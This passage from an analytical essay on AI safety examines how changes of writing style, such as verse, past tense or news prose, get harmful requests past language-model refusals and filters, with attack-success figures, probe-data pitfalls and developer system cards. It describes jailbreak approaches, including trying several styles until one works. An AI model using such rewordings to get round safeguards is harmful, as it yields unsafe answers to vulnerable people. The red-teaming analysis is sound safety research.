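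A filter for fluent requests therefore has to recognise harmful purposes, and some filters have done this poorly. Ren and colleagues' requests got past Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from 2024, and OpenAI's filters for its o1 models missed most past-tense requests.

A more recent dataset shows how hard it is to remove superficial cues from a filter's training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes pairs of harmful and harmless requests for training probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A language model wrote the pairs, starting from 183,660 public test requests, and the researchers excluded openly incriminating words from the harmful side. Some common words still correlated with the labels. Among pairs where only one request contained "never", it was the harmful one in 13,896 more pairs than the harmless one. For "own", it was the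 harmless one in 14,815 more pairs. A probe could learn the language model's word habits instead of the difference in purpose, and might then fail on requests that people write.

Blocking known examples also works less well when requests vary widely. Hu and colleagues measured the average similarity between attacks of the same kind, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Their diffusion requests scored 0.178, lower than both optimised strings and random alterations.

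Whether a request was optimised does not determine how easily a filter can recognise it. PAIR is an optimised attack but produces ordinary prose, while a message in cipher looks strange even though nobody tuned it to a model. A filter that checks the model's answer instead of the request avoids much of the problem, if it can recognise harmful content in the style the answer is written in.

### How often people write this way

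There seems to be no published breakdown of harmful requests from real users by style. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers, but gives no results by style. Researchers have instead tried to imitate real requests. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, annotators wrote questions in everyday language and avoided scenarios that might come from a film. These questions are probably closer to real requests than machine-written poems are, but they still reflect the annotators' idea of a harmful request.

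Without figures for traffic, it is impossible to calculate how many unsafe answers a style causes. For each style *s*, let *n*ₛ be the number of harmful requests that arrive in it. The expected number of unsafe answers is then

Σ *n*ₛ × ASRₛ

Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests, 1% of them in verse, and its models have the average ASRs from the poetry study. The 9,900 prose requests would get about 800 unsafe answers, and the 100 poems about 43. Verse would produce as many unsafe answers as prose only if it made up about 16% of harmful requests. For Qwen3-Max, which was much safer than the average model in prose but not in verse, that share would be 5%. News prose and chat are far more common than verse, so a smaller effect in those registers could matter more.

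Some people trigger the weakness without trying to get around a safeguard. A reporter may write a question in the style of a newspaper, or someone in distress may write a poem about self-harm. In the poetry study, the ASR for requests about suicide and self-harm rose from 8.3% in prose to 36.8% in verse. People who write this way in earnest may be the ones most at risk from an unsafe answer, and the relevant figure for them is the average ASR for their style of writing.

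Someone who chooses a style on purpose can try several and keep the one that works, so the worst case matters more. This takes little skill. The poetry study assumes an attacker who can send only one text message and knows nothing about the model's internals. Computing a gradient-optimised string requires access to a model's gradients, although anyone can copy a published one. The number of people who choose a style deliberately can also change quickly. News coverage of the poetry study may have given people the idea of trying verse, in which case past traffic would underestimate the problem.

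### What developers report

Developers publish more about jailbreaks in general than about style. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for challenging prompts, fixed jailbreaks and jailbreaks over several turns, but none for style. In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is weak evidence of how Astra handles harmful requests in ordinary registers or on other subjects.

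The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and threat modelling. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card for Anthropic's latest models under headings such as harmlessness, prompt injection and malicious influence campaigns, with none for style. Style may still be tested under another heading, since a collection of fixed jailbreaks may well contain poems. But a reader who sees only a combined score cannot tell whether a model has improved on poems, on optimised strings or on both.

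It is unclear whether Google tested Gemini 4 for changes of style. MLCommons' jailbreak results, as the poetry study reproduces them, are divided by kind of harm rather than by technique, so, like a combined score, they don't show the effect of style changes separately. OpenAI's 2025 test of Claude models is a partial exception among developers. It included a separate finding on purely stylistic changes, but the models it covered are now more than a year old.

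Anthropic describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This covers both optimised strings and poems written to get around a refusal. It does not clearly cover a person who gets an unsafe answer while writing in a normal register, because neither the wording nor the purpose is unusual. A developer that looked only for jailbreaks in this sense could miss such failures.

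According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Sending both the same requests in prose and verse would help to show how much of the resistance to a style comes from those safeguards and how much comes from the model's own refusals.

### The case for a distinct failure mode

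Style shifts are worth treating separately from optimised attacks partly because they have a different cause. An optimised string exploits details of a particular model's computation, while a style can work because refusal training contained few examples of it. Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation, since safety examples written only as commands left a model almost unprotected against conditional requests. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Voices Across Registers* that register drove failures more than a request's template or length.

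Different causes should need different remedies. Ren and colleagues propose covering more kinds of wording and related topics in safety training. Models trained on their broader data resisted their conversations much better but became somewhat less useful. Hu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model needs both varied requests and embedding changes in its training.

However, training against style shifts also helps against optimised attacks, more than the reverse. On Llama 3 8B, training on varied requests alone cut the ASR of gradient-optimised strings and of PAIR by about half, while training with embedding changes on a fixed set of requests lowered the ASR of diffusion samples by only 10 points. The researchers had selected the varied requests because they succeeded against the model being protected, which may explain part of this overlap.

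Optimised attacks and natural style shifts also need different measures. The worst-case attack success rate suits an optimised attack, but the harm from a natural shift also depends on the average success rate in each style and on how many people write in that style. Nobody outside the companies that run the models can yet calculate that harm for real traffic.

### The case against, and the replies

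Critics of the distinction can point out that style shifts and optimised attacks both involve a failure to generalise. A string of odd characters and a request in verse can both lie outside the safety training data, and Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation covers both encoded text and unfamiliar styles. The word "natural" also has no settled meaning. Ren and colleagues count deliberately modified harmful requests as a malicious shift, which would include poems that researchers make from test requests.

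Supporters can reply that almost any mistake by a trained model is a failure to generalise. The distinction is useful if it predicts which training will help, and results on Llama 3 8B suggest it sometimes does. But that experiment distinguished requests likely to occur with harmful answers in natural text from requests that work mainly on one model. Neither group consists of styles such as verse or news prose, so the result supports a difference in coverage more directly than a difference in style.

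Another objection is that attackers can search over styles. Someone who tries the past tense, a poem and a news report, and stops when one works, is running a simple search, even if each shift is unoptimised. Repeated attempts make even a modest average ASR dangerous. If developers must defend against such attackers anyway, a separate category for style may add little, because a model that withstands every style also protects people who use one by accident.

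Some defences stop an attacker's search for a prompt that works but leave the model's underlying weakness in place. OpenAI reports that its safeguards now handle context across conversations better. Such a safeguard could detect an account that sends many versions of the same harmful request. It could do little to protect someone who asks only once, in a register the model handles badly. A developer could therefore see fewer successful attacks while the risk to that person stayed the same.

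Many style tests also hide the goal of the request, which may be the most serious objection. The hand-written poems, the literary forms with an interpretation task, and the conversations of Ren and colleagues all do this. A model may fail these tests because it does not recognise what the person wants, and hiding the goal can cause the same failure in plain prose.

Some style changes, such as using the past tense or technical terms, have an effect even when the request's goal is plain. But these two changes can also alter the request's apparent purpose or remove incriminating words, so neither changes style alone. Changing only the variety of Arabic had little effect. The evidence for a distinct failure mode is therefore stronger when safety training fails to cover certain wordings and apparent purposes than when only the style changes.
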